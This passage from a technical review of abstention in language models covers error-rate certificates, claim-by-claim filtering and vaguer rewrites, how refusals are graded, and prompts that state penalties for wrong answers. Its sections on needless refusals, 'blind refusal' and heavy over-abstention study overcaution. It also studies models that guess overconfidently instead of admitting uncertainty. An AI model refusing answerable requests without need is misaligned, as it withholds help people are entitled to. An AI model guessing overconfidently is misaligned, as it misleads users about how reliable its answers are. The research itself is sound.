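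A grader that passes wrong answers has the opposite effect. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers, of which 80 are wrong, and a judge model marks 50 of the 80 as correct and makes no other mistakes. The measured error rate is then 3%, with a binomial upper bound of about 4%, so the developer would certify a 5% limit for a system with an 8% error rate. Collecting more answers makes this worse, because the bound moves closer to 3%.

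Random label flips also pass some wrong answers, but a selective system releases mostly correct answers, so false alarms outnumber missed errors. There is no reason to expect a judge model's mistakes to be balanced. A judge that shares the answering model's misconceptions will tend to pass the confident errors that the threshold should catch. High agreement with human graders does not rule this out.

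The developer can use Lee and colleagues' identity to repair the certificate. If people check a random sample of the answers the judge passed, the developer can put an upper bound on the rate of missed errors and add that bound to the measured error rate. This takes fewer human verdicts than grading the whole calibration set by hand.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate limits the average rate at which the grader would mark answers wrong, for questions like those in the calibration set. Error rates can still differ widely between groups of questions. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B.

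The same confidence score had defined both difficulty and the threshold, which could have exaggerated the problem. When another model's score defined difficulty, the limit was still violated in 31% to 39% of trials. A separate threshold for each difficulty level kept violations at 2% for Qwen and Llama, and at 7% for the weaker Gemma-3-4B.

Salem and colleagues' full method certifies every group at once. On ARC-Challenge it eliminated violations for Qwen and Llama, but the share of questions Qwen answered fell from 85% to 48%. They then found that a single threshold set to answer the same share of questions protected the groups about equally well, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. A developer could not have set that threshold in advance, because it was matched to the full method's coverage on the test questions.

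Changing the prompt can also invalidate a certificate. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then used it with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The error rate among answers was 20%, twice the 10% limit. A new threshold for the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 7%, but the system then answered 36% of questions instead of 67%. Calibrating a new threshold also requires a minimum number of graded examples. With 25, the upper bound on the error rate is 11% even if every answer is correct, so a 10% limit cannot be certified.

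In the same study, Salem and colleagues tried to move a threshold from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, where the models answer in free text. The system did not answer any questions, even when they set the threshold using up to 500 graded questions from TriviaQA alone. They attribute this to differences between the two datasets, but that cannot explain why the system also failed when they used only TriviaQA. The confidence score probably did not pick out any large group of answers with an error rate safely below 10%.

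## Experiments on abstaining claim by claim in long answers

A single threshold on confidence releases a whole answer or withholds it. That makes sense for a name or a date, but a biography contains many statements, and a few are often wrong. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, two false. A strict grader counts the whole text as an error, while a lenient one gives it a risk of 20%. Either way, the system must release both errors or withhold eight correct claims. If it could withhold just three claims, including both false ones, its risk would be zero at 70% coverage.

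Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), five models wrote biographies averaging about 50 claims each. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being right and errors are independent, a 50-claim biography has only an 8% chance of being free of errors. At 0.99 per claim, the chance is 61%. If Chow's rule is applied to the whole text and set to reject any answer with more than a 0.2 probability of error, it would withhold the biography in both cases.

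The rule works again if losses add up over claims, because the system can then apply it to each claim separately.

### Splitting, scoring and filtering

To abstain claim by claim, a system splits its answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Jennifer Coolidge is an American actress" becomes one claim about her nationality and one about her profession. The system then gives each claim a confidence score, drops those below a threshold, and rewrites the rest as readable text. A language model usually does the splitting and rewriting.

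Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, added a statistical guarantee to this procedure and tested it on GPT-4. Their best confidence score came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported the claim. For each answer in a calibration set, they found the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim was true. For example, if a biography contains two false claims, one supported by one of the five extra answers and the other by three, the threshold for that biography is four.

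The filter for new answers uses a high quantile of these thresholds, which is the 21st smallest for 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%. A new answer from the same source then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims after filtering, averaged over calibration sets. A safe threshold always exists because removing every claim removes any false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked by hand the claims in 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three datasets. About a quarter of the biographies were free of false claims before filtering, and the filter raised this to about 80% while keeping about half of the claims. On questions from real web searches, the filter raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims. Most of the biographies lost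 about half their claims, so the filter was not simply deleting every claim from the hard ones.

With only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, the measured share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits. The guarantee also depends on the rebuilding step neither adding nor removing claims.

### When little survives the filter

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied claim filtering to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, the counting score kept only 24% of the claims on average. A learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

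They then tried a method that aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and gives each answer its own probability of containing no false claim. For a question about the shingles vaccine, requiring a 90% probability removed nearly the whole answer, while lowering it to 63% kept almost all of it. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers contained no false claims. But a reader told that a medical answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors still doesn't know which sentences are likely to be wrong.

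The medical labels are also weak evidence of truth. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and judged whether a reference response supported each claim. Language models had also written many of the references. A correct claim that the reference leaves out could be labeled false.

Cherian and colleagues also filtered 8,516 short biographies. The confidence scores tracked the truth less well here, so the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography. A single threshold failed more often for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. A threshold that varied with the topic evened out the failures by removing more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

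The guarantee also counts an emptied answer as a success. If a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and 30 of the other 40 contain no false claim, the success rate is 90% overall but 75% among answers with any content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting both rates and the share of answers that keep at least one claim. They also measure whether the filtered text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

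Their tests gave models a reference text with each question. Even with this help, strict targets often produced empty or nearly empty answers. The guarantee also failed when test questions differed from the calibration questions, or when the tests included distractors. Small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

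Deleting a doubtful claim can also remove correct information. In a 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so almost two decades earlier. A filter would delete the whole claim, including the correct information that the James Webb telescope has taken pictures of such planets.

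Goren and colleagues call their alternative selective abstraction. After splitting the answer into claims, the model states a confidence from 0 to 100 for each one. For every claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly general versions. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe", and the last option is to omit the claim. The model gives each version a confidence, using the original claim's confidence as a starting point. The system selects the most specific version above the threshold, and the model combines the selected versions into a new text.

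With a threshold of 75%, this rule would give the minor painter's birth decade, as the earlier calculation did. Unlike that calculation, the rule does not account for how much a decade is worth to the reader. It depends on each version being implied by the one before it. Goren and colleagues inspected 582 steps by hand, and in 96% of them the new version was both implied by the previous one and less specific.

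They define risk as the share of claims in the final text that evidence does not support. Coverage is the information in the final text divided by the information in the original. To estimate the information in a claim, they count how many things of the same type it fits:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type).

For "Alan Turing was born in London", the counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so the claim has an information value of 0.39. "Born in England" is true of 135,340 people, so its value is 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the claim's information. "Alan Turing is a person" has a value of zero.

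The experiments used 183 biography requests from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on 38 subjects from the LongFact benchmark. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) for removing uncertain claims and for replacing them.

| Model | Biographies: remove | Replace | Improvement | LongFact: remove | Replace | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 35.61% | 0.140 | 0.125 | 10.65% |
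| gpt-oss-120b | 0.604 | 0.446 | 26.26% | 0.364 | 0.290 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.710 | 0.590 | 16.81% | 0.324 | 0.279 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.470 | 0.403 | 14.22% | 0.158 | 0.140 | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.459 | 0.411 | 10.47% | 0.303 | 0.273 | 9.93% |

Replacing claims did better than removing them in all ten comparisons, but the resulting text was often still unreliable. An AURC of 0.59 means that, averaged over coverage levels, at least 59% of gpt-oss-20b's claims had no support.

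Much of the benefit seems to come from rewriting claims at all, not from the series of versions. Selective abstraction improved on having the model revise each doubtful claim once by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, and it gave no gain on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Methods that worked on the whole text did worse. Goren and colleagues adapted Yona and colleagues' method of combining several sampled answers, and at the same coverage its risk was 16 points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact.

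Stated confidence was the best score tested on gpt-oss-120b's biographies, with an AUROC of 0.74 for claims. Average token log-probability reached 0.69, and P(True) only 0.35, which is worse than chance. Replacing claims still beat removing them by 27% when claims were ranked by log-probability, so the advantage does not depend on using stated confidence.

On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds for an ordinary answer and 281 seconds with selective abstraction, which lowered risk from 81% to 64% at 76% coverage. Raising the model's reasoning effort instead took 231 seconds and lowered risk only to 79%.

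Goren and colleagues also chose a threshold from calibration data to meet a target risk, and the average risk came close to it. Their theorem treats claims as interchangeable, but claims in the same biography may well be wrong together. The 55 or so biographies in a calibration set therefore probably provide less evidence than 2,750 independent claims would.

### Checking the fact-checker and the information measure

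An automated agent labelled the claims by searching Wikipedia. Goren and colleagues labelled 500 claims by hand, 273 as supported and 227 as unsupported. Against these labels, the agent had a precision of 0.922 (the share of claims it marked as supported that really were) and a recall of 0.905 (the share of supported claims it marked as supported). It therefore wrongly rejected about 26 supported claims and wrongly accepted about 21 unsupported ones.

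At that recall, a text with no errors would have a measured risk of nearly 10%. GPT-5.2's measured risks are about this size, so the agent's mistakes may account for much of them. If vague claims are easier to confirm on Wikipedia than precise ones, abstraction would also lower the measured risk of claims that were already correct.

The information measure is rougher. Goren and colleagues compared 500 of its values with estimates from an AI agent with web search. The correlation was 0.75, and the average gap was 0.135, slightly more than the difference between the values for "born in London" and "born in England". The measure also doesn't account for importance. Any claim that fits exactly one person has the maximum value of 1, whether it gives a scientist's greatest discovery or her childhood address.

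In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the original or the abstracted answer was more useful in 100 unlabelled pairs, judging each pair three times. The majority verdict favoured the abstracted answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25. For GPT-5.2, however, the original won 12 times and the abstracted answer only 3. GPT-5.2 had the largest improvement in AURC, yet abstraction made its answers less useful more often than any other model's, probably because they contained fewer errors to remove.

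### Where one claim ends

If risk is the share of claims that are false, it depends on how the system splits the text into claims. Suppose a model writes that Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 25, 1897, when she was in fact born on July 24. If the sentence is one claim, the risk is 100%. If nationality, profession and date are separate claims, it is 33%. Splitting the date into day, month and year lowers it to 20%, although the text has not changed.

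Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that there is no agreed way to split text into claims. The choice of split affects their main guarantee less, because one false claim makes an answer a failure regardless of how many true claims it contains. It does affect the share of claims kept. In Goren and colleagues' study, each model split its own answers, and the average biography had 29 claims for Qwen3-4B and 70 for gpt-oss-120b. Some of that gap is surely due to length, but some may be due to differences in splitting, which makes risk hard to compare across models.

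### Claims that depend on other claims

A claim can be true but make no sense without another claim. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, describe a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. An ordinary claim filter removed the second calculation but kept the step that relied on it.

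Rubin-Toles and colleagues require every claim to be deducible from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and the filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps every claim it depends on. On mathematics problems, this method reached 90% factuality under the stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph often missed its target. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

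Dependence between claims matters less in biographies. Goren and colleagues found 114 dependencies among 619 claims in ten biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, but abstraction left the dependent claim unclear in only four cases.

### Misleading omissions and safe padding

Removing a claim can mislead a reader even if everything left is true. One of Goren and colleagues' examples is an answer by Qwen3-30B about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign. In the original answer, the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million later. Abstaining at a threshold of 90 removed the larger sum and the word "additional", leaving only the $2.8 million. A reader would underestimate the total about fortyfold, yet the measured risk fell from 55% to 35%.

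Filtering caused a similar problem in one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples. GPT-4's answer listed four people called John Estes and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist, so a user interested in the football player would get a confident answer about the wrong man. Neither study measures how often this happens. Chen and colleagues' test of whether enough information remains to address the question would catch some cases, but an answer can pass it and still lack a vital warning.

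Padding an answer with safe claims lowers its risk without correcting anything. A biography with two false claims out of ten has a risk of 20%, and adding ten safe claims halves it. Atabuzzaman and colleagues use a similar share for image descriptions, and note that removing a true claim can raise it. Removing one of the eight true claims from the original biography would raise its risk to 22%. Limiting the number of false claims instead of their share avoids this problem.

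Selective abstraction has a mild form of the same flaw, because risk counts every claim equally while coverage weights claims by information. Suppose three of ten claims are false and the system catches two. Deleting those two leaves one error in eight claims, or 12.5%, while replacing them with vague true statements leaves one in ten, or 10%. At the strictest threshold in Goren and colleagues' examples, a biography of the film director George Cukor ends with the statement that he was an older adult at the end of his life, which lowers the risk as much as a correct birth date would.

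### Answers with nothing to check

Many requests do not call for facts. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as true, so an essay consisting only of opinions would pass their filter with a perfect score. A fact-checker that marks a claim as unsupported when it finds no evidence would instead give a short story a risk near 100%, because its events never happened.

Goren and colleagues also tried selective abstraction on advice and forecasts, but they did not score the results because they had no suitable definition of risk or information. One user asked why a friend had not replied for three days after an argument. The original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or simply busy. At a threshold of 90, the answer said only that the friend "might be experiencing something". The original was already hedged and made no checkable claim, so abstraction removed the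 useful part without correcting any error.

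## Annotation and user studies of refusals

It is hard to tell whether "your friend might be experiencing something" is an answer or a refusal. This problem arises because a language model draws its refusals from the same distribution as its answers, whereas a classifier has a separate symbol for rejection.

### Declining at random

Suppose a model asked for the hottest planet writes "Venus" with probability 0.4, "Mercury" with probability 0.15 and some form of "I don't know" with probability 0.45. A user who asks twice may get a refusal and then an answer. When the model does answer, it is right with probability 0.4/0.55, or 0.73, so answering has an expected loss of 0.27. If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the system should always abstain, since the model's mixture of answers and refusals has an expected loss of 0.24. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that,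 in general, a system's expected value is linear in its probability of declining, so the best probability is 0 or 1 unless the two actions tie.

The number of ways to word a refusal also matters. If ten wordings share the 0.45 equally, each has a probability of 0.045, so "Venus" is the most probable text and software that releases the most probable text would always answer. If the model had only one phrase for declining, the same software would always decline, even though the model contained the same information about planets.

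Confidence scores don't distinguish refusals from other text. If all ten sampled replies mean "I don't know", semantic entropy is zero, so a selector would release this refusal first, and a grader that marks refusals wrong would record a confident error. Coverage also depends on whether a released refusal counts as an answer. If a selector releases 80 of 100 replies and 15 of those are refusals written by the model, coverage is 0.80 if refusals count and 0.65 if they don't.

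### The line between refusals and answers

A model may write a plain "I don't know", hedge an answer, answer part of the question, ask what the user meant, or refer the user to a doctor or a website. One widely used scheme for separating such replies from answers comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2024. A judge model labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Coverage is the share of replies labeled correct or incorrect, and selective risk is the share of those that are incorrect.

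Suppose a grader labels 100 replies as 40 correct, 30 incorrect and 30 not attempted. Coverage is 0.70 and selective risk is 0.43. If a more generous grader labels ten vague wrong answers "not attempted" instead, coverage falls to 0.60 and risk to 0.33, even though the replies are the same.

Moon used the SimpleQA template and notes that its third label is a judgement about content, so a reply can count as an abstention without declaring one. Moon's alternative grader marks a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure", "unable to answer" or "unknown". Otherwise, it marks the reply correct if an accepted answer appears in it and wrong if not. The table applies this rule to six possible replies to the question of how many moons Venus has (the right answer is none). The last column gives the label a careful three-way grader would probably choose.

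| Reply | Phrase rule | Three-way grader |
|---|---|---|
| "None." | correct | correct |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it has none." | abstention | correct |
| "It has one, but the name is unknown." | abstention | incorrect |
| "Venus is the second planet from the Sun." | incorrect | not attempted |
| "Do you mean natural moons only?" | incorrect | not attempted |
| "NASA's website lists the moons of every planet." | incorrect | not attempted |

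These differences can dominate a result. Moon coded 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, in both ways. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and an abstention earned nothing. To isolate the effect of the coding, Moon judged every answered question by the answer the model gave when told never to abstain. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published counts and scores.

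| Three-way grader | Phrase rule | Replies | Right answers | Points under the grader | Points under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | answer | 234 | 121 | −218 | −218 |
| abstention | answer | 143 | 26 | 0 | −325 |
| answer | abstention | 64 | 35 | −52 | 0 |
| abstention | abstention | 559 | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | −270 | −543 |

The coding therefore changes the average score by 0.273 points per reply. Moon's two utility scores differ by 0.309 in total. The remaining 0.036 arises because one score is based on the reply itself instead of the answer the model gives when told never to abstain.

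Most of the difference comes from the 143 replies that never declared a refusal but, according to the grader, did not attempt an answer. About a quarter of them hit the 256-token limit before finishing. Few people would call an unfinished reply a refusal, but neither of the other two grades fits it better.

Across the 12 model versions in Moon's main comparison, 12.7% of replies were abstentions recognised by both the grader and the phrase rule, and another 7.7% were recognised only by the grader. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were recognised only by the grader. In one model trained to reason, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%.

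Moon's earlier check of the two graders showed that the three-way grader is more accurate than the phrase rule. A second judge model agreed with the three-way grader about whether the model had abstained on 97.5% of replies. On 100 replies from a later experiment, half of them chosen as hard cases, the three-way grader matched the reviewed labels 89% of the time and the phrase rule 52%. But the phrase rule does measure whether a reply plainly told users that it contained no answer, which matters to them.

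Lists of phrases used to detect abstentions need exceptions for particular questions. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, count "unknown", "I don't know" and replies that begin with "I'm sorry" as abstentions, but leave out a bare "none" because it can be the correct answer. "Unknown" can also be correct, for example when the question is who wrote *Beowulf*.

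Yu and colleagues score abstentions as incorrect, so their overall accuracy figures don't show how accurate one of their comparison methods was on the questions it answered. Mistral 7B, trained with this method to state its confidence, declined 34.5% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts. Its overall accuracy was 24.6%, the same as that of the untrained model, which answered nearly everything, but it was right on about 38% of the questions it answered. On NQ-Open, it declined 27.6% of questions and was right on about 27% of the rest, compared with 42% for the untrained model, so abstentions explain only part of its lower accuracy. The untrained figures are averages over 16 random answers and the trained ones come from a single answer, so small differences mean little.

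The same training led Llama 3.1 8B to state a confidence of zero on 32.6% of HotpotQA questions, but only 6.9% of its replies counted as abstentions. Most of the other zero-confidence replies still gave an answer. A stated confidence of zero warns a reader about as strongly as "I don't know", yet the coding treats these replies as ordinary answers.

### Stopping part-way through a solution

Reasoning models write out many steps before the final answer, so a wrong answer can waste a lot of computation. Davidov and colleagues propose that a system abandon a solution once it looks unpromising. They add an abstention symbol to the vocabulary that ends the text and hands the question to a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward between them. At every token, the system applies Chow's rule: it estimates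 the probability that the finished solution will be correct and stops if this is below the reward for abstaining.

A probe on the language model's hidden state produces the estimate, and the surrounding software stops generation, so the model does not learn to write the symbol. Rejection is thus a separate action again, as in classification. To train the probe, the researchers generate complete solutions and label every position 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

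If the estimates are exact, the rule does at least as well as finishing every solution or abstaining on every question, but it can still stop too soon. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and the current chance of success is 0.4. After 50 more tokens, that chance will be either 0.8 or 0, with each equally likely. The rule stops now and earns 0.5. A system that waited would earn 0.8 half the time and could abstain for 0.5 otherwise, averaging 0.65. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal only when the underlying model is already the best possible.

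The method was tested on two fairly small models. The table gives each method's accuracy on the problems it answered when it abstained on 90% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No abstention | Best method deciding before any text | Best method deciding after 100 tokens | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

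On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, both models reached 92% accuracy when abstaining on 10% of problems, up from 87% and 88%. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on the competition problems as a probe trained on those problems. At 10% abstention, stopping at any token saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding whether to abstain before the first token. At 90% abstention, it saved 92% to 95% as many.

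The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a probe that judges the finished solution. The reward in this framework does not penalize token use, so a perfect judge of finished solutions would score at least as well as any rule that stops early. The results show that stopping at a flexible point beats deciding at a fixed early point, but not that half a solution contains as much evidence as a whole one.

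### How users rate refusals

Most research on how people react to refusals concerns requests declined for safety reasons. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five responses that GPT-4o wrote to the same query: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to another topic or source, partial compliance and full compliance. Users rated, among other things, how far each response complied with the request and how well it matched their expectations. Partial compliance gives general information that nobody could act on. The study classifies it as a kind of refusal, but Moon's phrase rule would count it as an answer because it contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry".

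*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises two findings. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that users consider brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that explain or redirect. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that users view unexplained refusals more negatively than replies that give safe general information and withhold the harmful details. Both findings suggest that the cost of declining depends on what the reply says as well as on the decision to decline.

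A measure that records only whether a model refused misses this difference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* therefore codes responses in three layers. The first separates compliance from non-compliance, and the other two apply only to non-compliant responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) produced different styles of refusal in the same model by shifting its internal activations in several directions. When asked for ways to steal money from an old lady, the model reliably refused under every direction, but its typical reason differed by direction. In one of the five categories, for example, the model cites its inability to act.

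Developers have begun to train for these differences. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, replaces the choice between complying and refusing with a graded reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits both direct help and indirect help, such as a safer alternative. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, made less severe mistakes, and was substantially more helpful. Human and automated evaluations favoured the new method, but these were OpenAI's own evaluations, and the two models differ in other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse and changes only the text that follows, steering it towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

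These ratings of safety refusals may apply only partly to a model that declines because it does not know. A bare "I don't know" is probably as annoying as a bare "I can't help with that", but the losses differ. Chow's rule assigns no loss to a correct answer, whereas correct instructions for making a poison are more harmful than incorrect ones. The ratings also do not give a value for c, the loss from a refusal relative to a wrong answer, because they only rank refusals against each other. To estimate c, researchers would have to ask users questions such as whether they would prefer a refusal or an answer with a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

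### Needless refusals

In the simplest sense, a refusal is needless if the model would have answered correctly. Chow's rule itself produces many needless refusals. At a threshold of 0.8, the system withholds every answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, and 70% of those refusals are needless. A high rate of needless refusals is therefore a fault only if refusing does more harm than the prevented errors would have done.

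Measuring the rate of needless abstentions requires the answer the model would have given. Moon obtained it by repeating each question with an instruction never to abstain. For the 143 undeclared abstentions, the model then answered correctly only 18% of the time, so few of them were needless. Davidov and colleagues' results allow a similar estimate. Of 1,000 GSM8K problems, Phi-3 would solve about 870. When the system abandons 100, it solves about 828 of the other 900, so about 42 of the abandoned solutions would have been right. The figure for Qwen is about 52.

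At 90% abstention, Phi-3 is 99% accurate on the remaining problems, but the same calculation gives about 771 correct solutions among the 900 abandoned, or 86%. Abandoning all 900 is better than answering them only if declining is less than 0.14 times as bad as a wrong answer.

No answer key shows which safety refusals are needless. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites work by Pattison and colleagues (2026) on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules regardless of whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd. Deciding which of these refusals are needless requires deciding which rules deserve to be followed, and people will disagree about that.

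### One cost or many

Let c(x, k) be the cost of declining question x with the refusal text k. If r is the probability that the system's answer is correct, it should answer when

1 − r ≤ the smallest c(x, k) among the refusals it could write.

Chow's argument still works, but the threshold varies with the question. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1. One user asks a trivia question, where the system's answer has probability r = 0.75 of being correct and a refusal has a loss of 0.1. Another user needs the time of the last train, where r = 0.70 and a bare refusal has a loss of 0.4. The system should decline the first question and answer the second. No single threshold on r can do this, because the answer it should withhold is more likely to be correct than the one it should give. A risk-coverage curve that ranks answers by r therefore does not include this policy.

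Better refusals also change when the system should answer. If it can send the traveller to the station's live timetable, the penalty for declining might be only 0.15, in which case it should decline. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own fixed reward for abstaining. They suggest making the reward depend on the question and the text so far, since a nearly solved problem is worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

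For some systems, a fallback can restore the single cost of declining that reject-option theory assumes. Suppose every question the system declines goes to a reviewer who costs £2 per question and is wrong 5% of the time, and that a wrong answer costs £40. Declining then costs £2 plus 5% of £40, or £4 on average, so c is £4/£40, or 0.1. The user gets an answer either way and never reads a refusal. Deferring doubtful medical images to a specialist works like this.

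However, the cost is constant only if the reviewer is equally good at all the withheld questions. If questions that are hard for the model are also hard for people, and the reviewer gets 20% of them wrong, declining costs £10 and c is 0.25.

In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) tested automatic fallbacks for questions declined by a very small model that copied answers from passages. In one, a second model re-examined the ten most probable answers to each of these questions. At one threshold on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised coverage from 62.6% to 72.4% and the error rate from 19.9% to 21.8%. These figures imply that about a third of the newly released answers were wrong, compared with a fifth of the original ones. The fallback still did slightly better than lowering the original threshold to reach the same coverage, which would have given an error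 rate of 22.6%.

They also considered showing a person two to five candidate answers for each declined question. They counted a question as answered correctly if the right answer was among the candidates, which assumes the person always picks it. But a person who could reliably pick "Venus" over "Mercury" might already have known the answer.

If the model declines in its own words, a program must also detect the refusal before it can pass the question to a fallback. Under Moon's phrase rule, none of the 143 undeclared abstentions would reach a reviewer. A separate selector or an abstention symbol avoids this problem, but a general-purpose assistant seldom has a reviewer available, so its users have only the information in the refusal.

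## Prompt experiments that state the cost of a wrong answer

A system that sends every doubtful question to a paid reviewer has one known cost of declining. A chat assistant has no such cost, but the prompt's author can specify one. The language model, rather than a separate program, then has to estimate its own chance of being right, calculate the threshold for answering if the prompt gives only a penalty, and compare the two to decide whether to answer as it writes its reply.

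### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero when p > λ/(1 + λ). If t stands for this threshold, the penalty is

λ = t/(1 − t).

If a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a confidence threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. An answer with a 0.75 chance of being right then scores 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 require penalties of 1, 9 and 99. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t, where t is the threshold.

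A prompt can set the same threshold without a penalty by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p on average, so answering scores better than abstaining when p exceeds t. Multiplying a score on the penalty scale by 1 − t and adding t converts it to this scale. The penalty is easy to get wrong. Moon notes that a 2025 preprint by Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

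### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. The penalty and the threshold are then both zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* article that such benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60%, and the one that guesses scores 64% on average. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, the first model gets 60 points and the second averages 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

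Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the prompt, and they tested this with four frontier models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Moon reports that in their test the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a system that always abstains. Moon ran four small open models on 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The table uses the penalty scale, on which always abstaining scores 0 and the lowest possible score is −3 at a threshold of 0.75 and −9 at 0.9.

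| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 | Abstained at 0.75 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | not given |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | not given |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | not given |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.36 | −1.17 | 88%, 86% |
| Tulu 3 8B | −1.95 | −6.17 | 24%, 22% |
| SmolLM3 3B | −2.27 | −6.65 | 18%, 20% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −2.47 | −7.33 | 11%, 12% |

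Moderate overconfidence is enough to produce scores like those of the frontier models. A model that answers half the questions and gets 70% of those right scores −0.1 at a threshold of 0.75 and −1.0 at 0.9. Different graders also scored the two halves of the table, so small gaps between them mean little. OLMo 3 scores close to GPT-5 at 0.75, but it did so by abstaining on 88% of the questions and getting all 24 of its answers wrong.

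### Stated costs and large models

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 did not much change how often 11 frontier models abstained or answered wrongly. The models could answer or abstain on school mathematics problems, medical examination questions and graduate-level science questions, with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. They typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

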